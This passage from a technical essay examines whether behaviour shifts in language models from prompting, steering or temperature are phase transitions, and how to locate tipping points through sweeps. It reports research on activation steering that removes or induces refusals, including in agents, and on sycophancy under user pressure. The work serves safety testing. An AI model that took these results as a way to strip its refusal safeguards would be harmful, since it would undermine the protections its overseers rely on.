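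$$\ln 9-(-\ln 9)=2\ln 9\approx 4.4.$$

The number of examples needed to raise the behaviour's probability from 10% to 90% depends on how much each one adds to the log-odds. With the invented values from earlier sections ($b=-6$, $\gamma=1.2$, $\alpha=0.4$, $a=1.5$), the rise runs from about 7 examples to about 25. The same rise is a change of about 4.4 in log-odds, so steering takes 4.4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.9 units of strength, at any prompt length.

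Some shifts happen over a much narrower range. Chang (2026), in *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories*, gave leading models two examples in which the minus sign meant plus, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. Every model then answered 11 to 8 − 3. If the probability of that answer rose from below 10 to above 90 per cent, each example added at least 2.2 to its log-odds on average.

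The width of the rise in examples also depends on how strongly training has suppressed the persona. With $b=-12$, the rise runs from 33 examples to 61, a width of 28 instead of 18, but the end point is only 1.9 times the starting point instead of 3.6 times. The shift therefore looks more gradual on a linear axis but sharper on a logarithmic one.

### Axis, decoding and averaging

The table shows how much of the horizontal axis each part of the first invented persona's curve takes up on a graph that runs from 1 to 128 examples.

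| Axis | Below 10% | From 10% to 90% | Above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in N | 5% | 14% | 81% |
| Logarithmic in N | 40% | 26% | 34% |

On the linear axis, the curve starts to rise almost at once and then levels off, which looks like fast learning. On the logarithmic axis, it stays nearly flat for a long stretch before climbing, which looks more like a switch. Bigelow and colleagues point out that a curve that is S-shaped in $N^{1-\alpha}$ should also look sudden against the logarithm of $N$. The steepest point moves from about 14 examples on the linear axis to about 16 on the logarithmic one, but the crossing point stays at 14.6 on both, which makes it the better landmark.

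Decoding, the step that turns the model's scores into text, can make the change more abrupt. Many programs divide the scores by a number called the temperature, $T$, before applying softmax. With two possible answers, the probability of the first is then $\sigma(L/T)$, where $L$ is its score minus the other's, so lowering $T$ makes the change steeper around $L = 0$.

| Temperature | Probability at 14 examples | Probability at 15 examples | Rise from 10% to 90% |
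|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 7 to 25 examples |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 10 to 19 examples |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 13.7 to 15.5 examples |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | immediate |

In every row, the fifteenth example adds the same 0.25 units to the model's log-odds. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most likely answer, so this small addition reverses the output completely. Chang's theory builds in the same kind of jump. It scores both the usual rule and the rule in the examples, and assumes that the model follows whichever scores higher.

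Averaging over prompts has the opposite effect, making shifts look more gradual. Suppose the starting log-odds are normally distributed across prompts, with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 2. About two thirds of the prompts then cross over between 7 and 24 examples. The average probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent between about 4 and 31 examples, while a typical prompt makes the same rise between 7 and 25. An average curve is never steeper than the steepest curve in it, so a steep average means that at least some individual prompts change abruptly. Averaging can also blur changes over training time. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, found that rapid changes during training came at different times for different prompts.

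### What would count as the size of the system

A phase transition in the strict sense becomes singular only in the limit of a large system. The single spin from the first section points up with probability $\sigma(2h)$ in a field of strength $h$. If $n$ spins are locked together so that they all point the same way, the probability is $\sigma(2nh)$, and it rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a change in field of $2.2/n$. The curve is a perfect sigmoid for any $n$, so we can't tell from a single curve how its width changes with $n$. To apply the criterion to a language model, we need some quantity that corresponds to $n$.

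Prompt length is one candidate for the system size, with steering strength $m$ as the control parameter. The additive formula rules out a transition of this kind, because its slope in $m$ is $a$ at every prompt length. Adding examples to the prompt moves the boundary, but its width stays at 2.9 units.

A different control parameter gives a different answer. Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels match the persona and the rest contradict it. Under the likelihood rule of Bigelow and colleagues, each contradicting label cancels a matching one, so

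$$L=b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}(2f-1).$$

With the invented values and 100 examples, the probability rises from 10 to 90 per cent as $f$ goes from 0.60 to 0.72. With 1,000 examples, the same rise occurs between 0.525 and 0.554, and in the limit of infinitely many examples it becomes a jump at one half, which would satisfy the strict criterion. More examples sharpen the shift for much the same reason that a larger poll identifies the winner of a close election more reliably. All the labels in the persona experiments matched the persona, so those data can't be used to test the prediction.

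Researchers have also proposed using the number of parameters as the system size. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) writes down a scaling law on this basis and labels it a hypothesis. By contrast, *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) treats parameter count as a control parameter and reports a transition as it grows. Janiak and colleagues saw steeper jumps in larger models, which hints at a phase transition but doesn't show that the width of the jump would shrink to zero as models grow.

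Physicists have stricter tests for phase transitions. One uses the Binder parameter, which describes the shape of the order parameter's distribution. In a second-order transition, curves of the Binder parameter for different system sizes intersect at the critical temperature, as *Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition in a context-sensitive random language model* (2024) explains. The paper applies such tests to a toy model that generates random symbols by simple rules. *Phase transition on a context-sensitive random language model with short range interactions* (2026) reports no transition for some settings of a related toy model, so the tests can give a negative result.

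### A transition in sampling temperature

Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024), in *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, applied the size criterion to a real language model, with sampling temperature as the control parameter and text length as the measure of size. They generated texts with a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, replaced the words with their parts of speech, and measured the share of proper nouns in each text. They then multiplied the variance of this share across texts by text length. If distant words were nearly independent, the variance would fall in inverse proportion to length, and the product would level off.

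Above a temperature of about 1, it levelled off. Below that temperature, it kept growing in proportion to text length, which implies that it would be infinite for infinitely long texts. Texts generated below that temperature were repetitive, and those generated above it were incomprehensible. Larger models and models trained on other languages gave similar results. In a partly trained model, the pattern was absent after 16 training steps and present after about 128, so it comes from learning language and not from the architecture alone.

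This is good evidence that a language model can have a transition in the strict sense, although any finite experiment must extrapolate to infinite length. Reports of transitions at other temperatures use different measurements. Arnold and colleagues found rapid changes near 0.02 and 0.5 in a smaller Pythia model, using ten-token continuations of one prompt. Nakaishi and colleagues also found that correlations near their critical temperature decayed as a power law of distance. Power-law decay alone would have been weaker evidence, because *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports power laws in an artificial language with no apparent critical temperature.

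These results don't show that a persona shift is a phase transition. The persona experiments measure one answer to one question, whereas changing the temperature affects every token of a long text. A comparable test would measure the share of in-character sentences in replies of increasing length. It would then check whether, near the tipping point, the variance of that share multiplied by reply length keeps growing as replies get longer.

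### Does the model switch back at the same point?

In a cold magnet, the field that flips the magnetisation upwards differs from the field that flips it back, an effect called hysteresis. *A Minimal Bifurcation Model of Load Imbalance in a Softmax Mixture-of-Experts Router* (2026) derives the same effect for a simplified router, the component that assigns tokens to specialised parts of some language models. Over a range of the control parameter, the router has two stable states. It stays in its current state until that state disappears, then jumps to the other, and jumps back only at a different value of the parameter.

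To test for hysteresis, an experimenter raises the control parameter slowly, lowers it again and compares the two switching points. *Decision-Related Cognitive Signatures from Fast-Slow Dynamics* (2026) applies this test to a model of decision-making and notes that a system can have several equilibria without showing observable hysteresis.

Steering a model on separate prompts can't produce hysteresis. The model computes its activations afresh each time, so a steering strength of 1 gives the same probabilities whether the previous run used 0 or 2. Likewise, deleting examples from a prompt takes the model back along the same curve it followed as they were added. In *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026), an agent without a stored emotional state showed zero hysteresis by construction. Hysteresis appeared when the agent had a state that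 persisted between turns.

Earlier turns in a conversation stay in the model's input, so they can keep affecting its answers after the user retracts them. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested this with a simulated user who repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, then told the model to ignore the earlier pressure. The tests covered 14 combinations of seven models and two question sets. The wrong answer often remained far more probable than it had been without the pressure. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on one set, the difference in probability was 0.66. Retractions, stronger reset instructions and requests to double-check each restored normal behaviour in only 2 or 3 combinations, while deleting the earlier turns restored it in all 14.

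Shnaidman calls the lingering effect "sycophancy hysteresis", but it is not hysteresis in the physical sense, because the reset adds text and doesn't return the control parameter to its old value. In the additive account, the reset would subtract less from the log-odds of the wrong answer than the pressure had added. The model recovered fully when the pressure was deleted, which supports this account because the model retained nothing apart from the text. Adding trusted evidence for the right answer also raised average accuracy from 37 to 93 per cent with the pressure still in the context.

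Liu (2026) reached a similar conclusion about steering within a reply in *Leverage Is Not Reach*. Liu steered single neurons, including one that makes a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer English questions in Chinese. Some effects continued after the steering stopped, but Liu attributes this to the text the model had already written rather than to a second stable state maintained by the neuron.

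The clearest evidence of two stable states comes from a modified form of text generation. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed a half-billion-parameter Qwen model's output back to it as a probability-weighted average of all token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) instead of a single chosen token. Each new average replaced the last one after a fixed prompt, so the input stayed the same length. At many settings of temperature and steering strength, the loop settled into a repeating cycle.

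Jones then swept across the settings, starting each run from the final state of the run at the neighbouring setting. At about 20 per cent of the settings in one region, the loop could reach either of two families of cycles, depending on its starting state. Hysteresis requires this kind of dependence. Jones also proved that two stable cycles coexist at one setting, but stresses that ordinary generation, with sampled tokens and a growing context, is a different system.

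Fine-tuning also makes lasting changes to a model's weights, so an experimenter could run a proper two-way test by training the model towards a behaviour and then back. Rao and colleagues came close to this when they alternated risky and safe financial advice, but the difference in answer length made their results hard to interpret.

Even without hysteresis, the current probability doesn't always determine how a model will respond to the next piece of evidence. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) compares predictions that nine open models reached in different ways, such as by reading a list of outcomes or a summary of it. In models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, a summary carried as much weight as a few dozen listed observations, whether it covered 8 observations or 64. So two prompts with the same log-odds can have different tipping points.

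### Rising variance as a warning

The variance of a yes-or-no answer is $p(1-p)$, so it rises before a persona shift whenever $p$ follows an S-shaped curve, even the curve of a single spin. In the invented example it is 0.05 at 5 examples, 0.18 at 10 and 0.25 at 15. Fluctuations also grow before some phase transitions, but this rise isn't evidence of one. Variance is stronger evidence when it exceeds what independent fluctuations would give by a factor that grows with size, as in the temperature experiment.

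Liu reports another possible sign of a phase transition. Just above the weakest steering that had any effect, the Qwen model took 96 tokens to switch to Chinese, and the delay varied widely between prompts. With slightly stronger steering, it switched at the first token. Liu compares this to the slowing and growing fluctuations that precede a continuous transition. A simpler mechanism would produce the same pattern without a phase transition when tokens are sampled. If each token has a small, constant chance $q$ of starting the switch, the average delay is $1/q$ tokens and its standard deviation is nearly as large, so both grow as $q$ shrinks.

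*Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) shows mathematically that stable motion in other directions can hide the rise in variance until just before a tipping point. This can happen when the measured quantity isn't aligned with the direction that is losing stability. A language model's activations have thousands of directions, so a measured quantity may be misaligned in this way. The dialogue study that found no rise in variance before failures therefore can't rule out a transition.

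### The dispute over metrics

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) recounts an earlier debate about whether abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy on tasks such as arithmetic against model size on a logarithmic axis, and found that it stayed flat and then rose steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring, and that continuous measures mostly showed smooth improvement.

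A steady improvement can look sudden because of how it is scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each right or wrong independently of the others, and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.001 to 0.03 to 0.35. A graph of correct answers would seem to show a sudden new ability, even though accuracy on each token rose by the same amount at each step.

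Later work has not settled the matter. Hong and Hong trained a network with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare, one character at a time, and found a distinct change in its vocabulary early in training, visible without a logarithmic axis. They regard their measures as continuous, but one measure counts correctly spelled words. A word is correct only if every letter is, so this measure has the kind of threshold Schaeffer and colleagues objected to.

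Lavie and colleagues found a stronger counterexample in a single attention layer that learns to copy the previous token. With standard softmax attention, two solutions became equally good at about 300 training sequences, and the best solution jumped from one to the other. The loss, a continuous measure, dropped abruptly at the same point. A simplified form of attention learned the same task through a second-order transition followed by a gradual crossover. So a learning curve can contain a real transition that no change of metric would remove, and a small change in architecture can make that transition smoother.

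If the additive account is right, how sharp a shift from prompting or steering looks depends on the metric, much as Schaeffer and colleagues described. A jump caused by a plateau would still appear under a different metric, because the log-odds themselves jump.

The additive kind of shift is not necessarily an illusion, because probability, unlike an arbitrary scoring rule, determines how often users see the behaviour. If a service answers a million questions, a rise in probability from 0.01 to 0.5 means about 490,000 more answers in character.

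### "Phase transition", "crossover" or "threshold"

Arnold and colleagues openly adopt a loose definition, in which a phase transition is a sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter changes. This lets them search for such shifts automatically, by comparing the distributions of a model's outputs on either side of each parameter value, without deciding beforehand which behaviour to measure. "Phase boundary" is also a convenient name for the line between two regions on a map with two controls, such as the one by Bigelow and colleagues.

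But the loose definition also covers sharp changes that don't involve many parts acting together or two stable states. Arnold and colleagues asked a chat model whether various whole numbers were larger than 42, and its output changed sharply at 42. This counts as a transition by their definition, though the model was only answering the question correctly. Pythia models showed another sharp change between the numbers 2020 and 2021, probably because their tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, encodes numbers up to 2020 as one token and those from 2021 as two. Hong and Hong cite a review in which Bahri and colleagues caution that, in deep learning, "phase transition" is a metaphor for a change of regime.

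"Threshold" is plainer but suggests that nothing happens below it, whereas in the additive account the first example changes the log-odds more than the fifteenth does. "Crossover", as Lavie and colleagues use it, describes a rapid but smooth change and fits the measured persona curves best. Someone who hears "phase transition" may expect the persona to persist after the examples are gone, which is impossible when each prompt starts afresh. They may also expect the shift to become narrower as models get larger, which the persona experiments didn't test.

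## Locating a tipping point in practice

Temperature and the choice of axis change how sharp a shift looks, but they do not move the crossing point. To find that point, an experimenter runs a sweep, setting the control parameter to a series of values and measuring the behaviour at each.

### From a sweep to a midpoint

The experimenter first chooses a readout, the measurement that stands for the behaviour. For a question with a one-word answer, the model's token probabilities give the exact log-odds in one run per prompt. If the probabilities are hidden, or the behaviour shows only in whole replies, the experimenter has to sample replies and have a judge label them. This is less precise. If about half of 100 replies show the behaviour, the estimated share has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

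Researchers also need to decide in advance how to average across prompts. If three prompts have log-odds of −2, −2 and 5, their average log-odds are 0.33, which puts the behaviour past its tipping point, but their average probability is 0.41, which puts it short of that point. The average probability is the better guide to how often users will see the behaviour.

Suppose someone wants to know how strongly they must steer a chat model before it answers in a persona more than half the time. They give the model the same 100 prompts at each of seven steering strengths, and a judge labels whether each reply is coherent and whether it is in character. The counts in this example are invented.

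| Strength m | Coherent replies out of 100 | In character, among the coherent | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 0.02 | −3.9 |
| 1 | 100 | 7 | 0.07 | −2.6 |
| 2 | 98 | 27 | 0.28 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 94 | 61 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 86 | 78 | 0.91 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 31 | 9 | 0.29 | −0.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | undefined |

The experimenter decided before the sweep to drop any strength with fewer than 80 coherent replies, which removes 6 and 8. Logistic regression then finds the straight line in log-odds that makes the remaining counts most probable:

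$$L=-4.13+1.59\,m.$$

The line crosses zero at $m = 4.13/1.59 \approx 2.60$. If the experimenter had kept all seven strengths and counted incoherent replies as out of character, the same regression would have given a slightly falling line with a midpoint of about −42.

Resampling, also called bootstrapping, gives an interval for the midpoint. The experimenter draws 100 prompts at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, refits the line to the replies to those prompts and records the new midpoint. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95 per cent of the midpoints form the interval. Here it would run from about 2.4 to 2.8 if a prompt's replies at different strengths were independent. It would be wider if the model switched behaviour more readily on some prompts than on others at every strength.

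A second round of sampling near the midpoint narrows the interval. With 200 more replies at each of the strengths 2.2, 2.6 and 3.0, the margin would shrink from about ±0.17 to ±0.09. Spreading the same 600 replies over the five usable strengths would shrink it to ±0.11, so sampling near the midpoint is only modestly more precise. The closer spacing also tests the shape of the curve. The fitted line predicts shares of 35 per cent at 2.2 and 65 per cent at 3.0, whereas a plateau with a sharp edge could give nearly 0 and nearly 100 per cent.

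The last step is to try new prompts. If 48 of 100 new prompts produced in-character replies at strength 2.2, where the line predicts 35, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. With the same slope, the new prompts would cross over at about 2.25, well outside the interval. The interval covers only prompts like those in the sweep, and Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the best strength varies with the prompt.

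The first three strengths alone, at which the model answered in character less than a third of the time, would have put the midpoint at 2.6, though with an interval nearly three times as wide. An early estimate like this assumes that the log-odds continue in a straight line, so it would fail if they plateaued.

Two adjustments are often necessary. When the control parameter is the number of examples, the experimenter fits $b$, γ and α instead of a straight line, then calculates $N^*$ from its formula. When a behaviour levels off below 100 per cent, a four-parameter logistic curve fits better because its floor and ceiling can vary. The curve's midpoint is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, so it may not be at a probability of one half.

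A sweep with badly placed strengths can miss the transition. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, by the independent researcher Lucas Pinto, gives an example from earlier data on steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to stop refusing requests. The measured rate was 0.72 at a strength of 4 and zero at 8, 12, 16 and 32, so the whole transition lay between 4 and 8, where nobody had tested any strengths. Pinto therefore fits a curve only if the sweep has at least five strengths that span at least a fourfold range and lie on both sides of the midpoint.

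### Letting each answer choose the next test

Perception researchers have long had to find thresholds from few answers, because people get tired and bored. Paire, Hillairet de Boisferon and Paeye (2022) compared three ways of doing this in *Empirical validation of QUEST+ in PSE and JND estimations*. In one task, participants saw two disks in turn and said whether the first was smaller or larger than the second. The threshold was the size at which they gave the two answers equally often.

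The method of constant stimuli tests a fixed set of values. Paire and colleagues used nine disk sizes and about 180 trials, many of which were uninformative because they were far from the threshold. In a staircase, the next size depends on the last answer: the disk gets a step smaller after "larger" and a step larger after "smaller". The size soon moves back and forth around the threshold, and averaging the last few turning points gives an estimate of it. QUEST+, a Bayesian method, keeps a probability for every possible threshold and slope. It updates these after each answer and picks the size that should reduce uncertainty most. Paire and colleagues stopped it after 64 trials.

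The same methods work on a steered model, with steering strength in place of size. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses plain bisection to find the strength at which average coherence falls to a chosen level. It starts with a range from 0 to 10, tests the middle and keeps the half containing that strength, so ten halvings narrow the range to less than 0.01. Bisection needs a reliable measurement at every step, because one wrong reading makes it discard the correct half for good.

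*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that boost individual features inside a model. The threshold is the boost at which a judge's average score for the model's first attempt falls to 30 out of 100. A single reply is poor evidence of that average because most replies are either on topic or completely derailed. The paper therefore uses probabilistic bisection, which tolerates noise by shifting probability between the two halves of the range without discarding either. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and a test at 5 suggests that it is higher. If such a reading is right 70 per cent of the time, the upper half now has a probability of 0.7. The next test is at about 6.4, which has half the probability on each side.

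Most adaptive methods assume that the response only rises. Chopin, Szinte and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds*, simulated responses that rise and then fall. This happens in depth perception, where people rely on the small difference between what their two eyes see and fail if it is too small or too large. For simulated observers whose performance only rose, Bayesian methods had a median bias below 1 per cent after 60 to 120 trials, compared with more than 3.5 per cent for a fixed sweep. When performance rose and then fell, every method that assumed a steady rise had a median bias above 4,000 per cent. Allowing for a fall reduced this to below 5 per cent. For the best two methods, allowing for a fall did not worsen the estimates at 120 trials, even when the response only rose.

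Steering produces the same kind of curve, because the behaviour disappears again once the steering is strong enough to make the output incoherent. A staircase that starts beyond that point gets an incoherent reply, records the behaviour as absent and increases the strength, moving further from the threshold. Starting from zero and labelling incoherent replies separately avoids this.

Adaptive sampling is less useful for testing models than for testing people. Models don't tire, and an experimenter can run every strength of a fixed sweep in parallel, whereas an adaptive method must wait for each answer before choosing the next strength. If token probabilities are available, one run gives the probability that a staircase needs many trials to estimate. Adaptive methods are most useful when each reply takes a lot of time or money, for example when an agent needs an hour to finish a task.

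### Sweeps across layers

A vector's effect depends on the layer, so the search has to cover both layer and strength. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) treats choosing them as a single search with a limited number of trials. For some concepts, even a coarse search quickly finds a good combination. For others, a small change in either setting from the best combination makes steering much less effective.

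*CBMAS* (Ismail, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that varies steering strength in small steps. It can also vary the layer where the vector is added and the layer where the result is read. To read a middle layer, it applies the model's final scoring step to that layer's activation, a technique called the logit lens. Each prompt offers two replies, labelled A and B, and ends just before the answer letter. The tipping point is the strength at which the difference between the scores for A and B crosses zero. The tool also measures how far the whole next-token distribution moves, as a check on fluency. It repeats the sweep with a random vector and with one at right angles to the steering vector.

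They tested the tool on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, with a vector for reassuring the user. When they added the vector at the first layer, the score difference at the second layer rose steeply with the vector's strength and crossed zero, but by the last layer the slope was shallow. Behaviour depends on the final scores, so a crossing at a middle layer is not a tipping point in behaviour. When they added the vector at the fourth layer, the score difference three layers later rose with strength, while the two control vectors had almost no effect.

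Neither control rules out that the vector could represent the letter A as much as reassurance. In the datasets, A is always the reply that shows the behaviour, and the vector is the difference between activations after "I choose (A)" and "I choose (B)". Swapping the letters in half of the prompts would show whether the letter matters. The tests also cover only the next token, so they don't show whether a longer reply would be reassuring.

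### Searching without a chosen behaviour

All these methods require someone to name the behaviour beforehand. The automatic search by Arnold and colleagues doesn't. For each point midway between two neighbouring values of the control parameter, it pools the outputs from a few values to the left and from the same number to the right. It then asks how well an ideal classifier could tell which side a text came from. A text $x$ from the left-hand side contributes

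$$2\,\frac{P_{\text{left}}(x)}{P_{\text{left}}(x)+P_{\text{right}}(x)}-1,$$

where $P_{\text{left}}(x)$ and $P_{\text{right}}(x)$ are the average probabilities of that text on each side. Texts from the right contribute in the same way, with the sides exchanged. The average is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if every text reveals its side. If the share of Yes answers were 0.2 on the left and 0.8 on the right, it would be 0.36. Peaks in this score mark candidate transitions.

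Arnold and colleagues calculated the probabilities from the model's token probabilities. If a model doesn't expose these, they suggest training a classifier on the sampled texts. The method needs many samples. In the test where they asked the model whether a number was larger than 42, they drew 10,280 ten-token continuations for each number.

When the log-odds between two answers rise steadily with steering strength, the score from closely spaced values is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it peaks at the tipping point. For examples in the prompt, the score peaks slightly earlier because later examples add less to the log-odds. With the invented values from earlier sections, the peak is at 12 or 13 examples and the tipping point is at 14.6.

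A peak can also be a false alarm. When Arnold and colleagues compared neighbouring checkpoints from a model's training, they found sharp peaks where the output changed severely at one checkpoint, then almost immediately changed back. Pooling six checkpoints on each side averaged these peaks out. A peak also doesn't show what changed, so someone still has to read the outputs. The method is best for finding where to look. An ordinary sweep with a chosen readout can then measure the boundary.

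### Predicting the outcome from the first few tokens

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of sweeps in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*. They steered three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts on 50 prompts, using two kinds of vector and between 18 and 45 strengths for each. The concepts ranged from using emojis to answering as a lawyer. A judge model labelled each of the 1.4 million replies as understeered (coherent but without the concept), successful, or oversteered (no longer a coherent answer). On a sample of 600 replies, its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels.

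As strength increased, understeering became less common and oversteering more common, so success rose and then fell. The location and width of the useful range varied widely between concepts. Some concepts went from understeered to oversteered after a small increase in strength, with almost no useful range between. The prompt also mattered, but less than the concept. Averaged over all strengths, success rates were 11 to 23 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of vector. In two of the models, vectors from a trained classifier needed strengths about 20 times larger than difference-of-means vectors did for a comparable effect. A safe strength for one concept or kind of vector is therefore a poor guide to the safe strength for another.

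Fan and colleagues then tried to predict the outcome without generating the full reply. They generated up to six tokens with the steered model, ran the unsteered model on the same text and compared the activations at several layers. A classifier made of many small decision trees predicted one of the three labels from features of this comparison. The most informative features measured direction, such as whether the activations had shifted along the steering vector.

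They scored the classifier with macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores on the three labels. F1 combines the share of predictions of a label that are right with the share of true cases the classifier finds, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier scored about 0.7 on concepts that were not in its training data, and about 0.8 on new prompts for concepts that were, with difference-of-means vectors. The first two tokens supplied more than three quarters of the predictive information in those tests.

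The classifier found 87 to 93 per cent of oversteered replies, but it mislabelled 20 to 37 per cent of successful ones as understeered, so it is better at detecting the breakdown point than the tipping point, where the concept first appears.

Even so, the classifier greatly reduces the amount of text that must be generated to find a working strength. For each prompt and concept, the researchers ranked all the strengths by predicted chance of success, then generated full replies in that order until one succeeded. With a limit of 20 full replies, this reached about 98 per cent of the success rate of trying every strength, using about 11 per cent of the tokens. It is fairer to compare it with a simpler method that tries strengths in increasing order and stops at the first success. The classifier needed about 40 per cent of that method's tokens.

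These savings don't include building the training data, which took about a day and a half on 15 GPUs for each combination of model and kind of vector. The approach is therefore worthwhile for someone who will steer the same model towards many concepts. The researchers tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters.

### From chat to agents

A tipping point measured in ordinary chat may move when the same model works as an agent. Pinto ran full sweeps in both settings, using a steering vector that either induced refusals or removed them. The task instruction was identical in both, but in the agent setting the model could reason, call dummy tools and read their fixed answers over several turns. Pinto fitted a four-parameter logistic curve in each test, using about 200 items, and resampled the items 10,000 times to get confidence intervals.

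| Model and test | Midpoint in chat | Midpoint as an agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, inducing refusals | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inducing refusals | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, removing refusals | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-7B, removing refusals | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma-3-12B, inducing refusals | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, inducing refusals | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |

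Strengths aren't comparable between models, but the ratios in the last column are. In four tests, the agent needed clearly less steering than the chat model. In the smaller Qwen model, any difference was too small to detect. In Llama, the agent needed more steering, with an interval for the shift from 0.78 to 1.27. Under a stricter rule that dropped the highest strengths, that interval ran from −0.03 to 1.59, so this increase is less certain than the decreases. The rules for including a test also made increases harder to observe, so finding one in six tests doesn't show how common increases are.

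The cause of the shifts is still unknown. Activations were 9 to 14 per cent shorter in the agent setting, which made a fixed push relatively larger. This would lower the midpoint in every model, so it does not explain why Llama's rose. Unlike the agent prompt, the chat prompt also contained an instruction encouraging compliance, so the tool format may not account for the whole difference.

Earlier work, including some of Pinto's own, compared the two settings by dividing the effect of steering in the agent by its effect in chat at a single strength. This ratio is misleading when the curve has shifted sideways. Suppose the log-odds rise by 2 per unit of strength in both settings, with a midpoint of 4 in chat and 5 in the agent. At a strength of 3, the probabilities are 0.12 in chat and 0.02 in the agent, so the ratio is 0.15. The ratio rises to 0.57 at a strength of 5 and 1.00 at 8, although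 the curves are the same. Someone who tested only at 3 would conclude that steering barely works in agents, while someone who tested only at 8 would see no difference between the settings.

Pinto found this pattern in real sweeps. In all five tests in that analysis, the ratio was below 1 at some strengths and above 1 at others. For Llama, the ratio ranged from 0.07 to 1.11. Llama and Qwen2.5-7B had similar ratios at one high strength each (1.00 and 1.04), although their midpoints had moved in opposite directions.

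A fitted midpoint can also mislead if the sweep runs past the point where output breaks down. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B to induce refusals, the agent's response rose almost to its maximum at a strength of 30, then fell to about zero at 43, where only about 1 per cent of its replies were coherent. The fitting program matched the fall instead of the rise and put the agent's midpoint at 37.1, compared with 16.7 in chat, an apparent shift of +20.4. The shift was −3.6 when measured from where the raw curves first crossed the halfway level.

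The program had made this worse by giving the least reliable point the greatest weight. Only two coherent replies remained at 43, too few to calculate an uncertainty, so the program used the smallest uncertainty it allowed. Pinto excluded the test and does not treat −3.6 as the corrected value, because the data can't identify a shift.

Because full sweeps take a lot of compute, Pinto also tried to forecast the shift from a quick measurement of how the vector changed next-token probabilities. This measurement had ranked the first four models, and then five, in the right order. Before running the sweep on Gemma-3-12B, Pinto registered a prediction that its midpoint would rise, and by more than Llama's relative to the scale of each model's strengths. The midpoint instead fell by 886, to 62 per cent of its value in chat. The earlier rankings were weak evidence because they covered so few models,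 and for now there is no validated substitute for sweeping both settings.

All the models tested are small and open. An automated AI research system designed and ran most of the experiments under Pinto's direction. The paper lists several errors in its controls, including a score described as controlled for length that still depended on reply length. Pinto reports that none of these errors changes the main fitted results.

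### What a safety test has to measure

Most safety tests check a model at one setting, such as a particular prompt or steering strength, and record a pass if the bad behaviour is rare. Two models can pass with the same score even though one is much closer to its tipping point. In the invented sweep, the fitted probability at a strength of 1 is 7 per cent and the tipping point is 2.6. Another model with the same probability at that strength, but whose log-odds rose by only 0.3 per unit, would tip at about 9.5. A tester can tell the two apart only by measuring at more than one setting, preferably on both sides of the tipping point.

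A probability of one half is usually far too high a limit for harmful behaviour. In the same sweep, the persona appears in 10 per cent of replies at a strength of about 1.2, less than half the distance to the tipping point. A developer who can accept at most 10 per cent should set that limit before running the sweep, then measure the distance to the strength at which the behaviour reaches it.

The test setting also has to match the one in which people will use the model. With the vector that removed refusals from Qwen2.5-7B, a strength of 10 is well below the chat midpoint of 17.0 but above the agent midpoint of 6.2. At that strength, a chat test would find less than half of the vector's full effect, even though the deployed agent would show more than half. Adding a safety margin to the chat result wouldn't reliably solve this, because the midpoint moved between the two settings by different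 amounts, and apparently in different directions, in different models.

For prompts, the developer usually can't fix the control parameter because users decide what to write and how much, so the sweep has to extend to the longest prompt the service accepts. If the behaviour never crosses the chosen level, the result is a lower bound, such as "more than 128 examples for these prompts". The result applies only to the model version tested, since further fine-tuning can change the starting log-odds and move the boundary.
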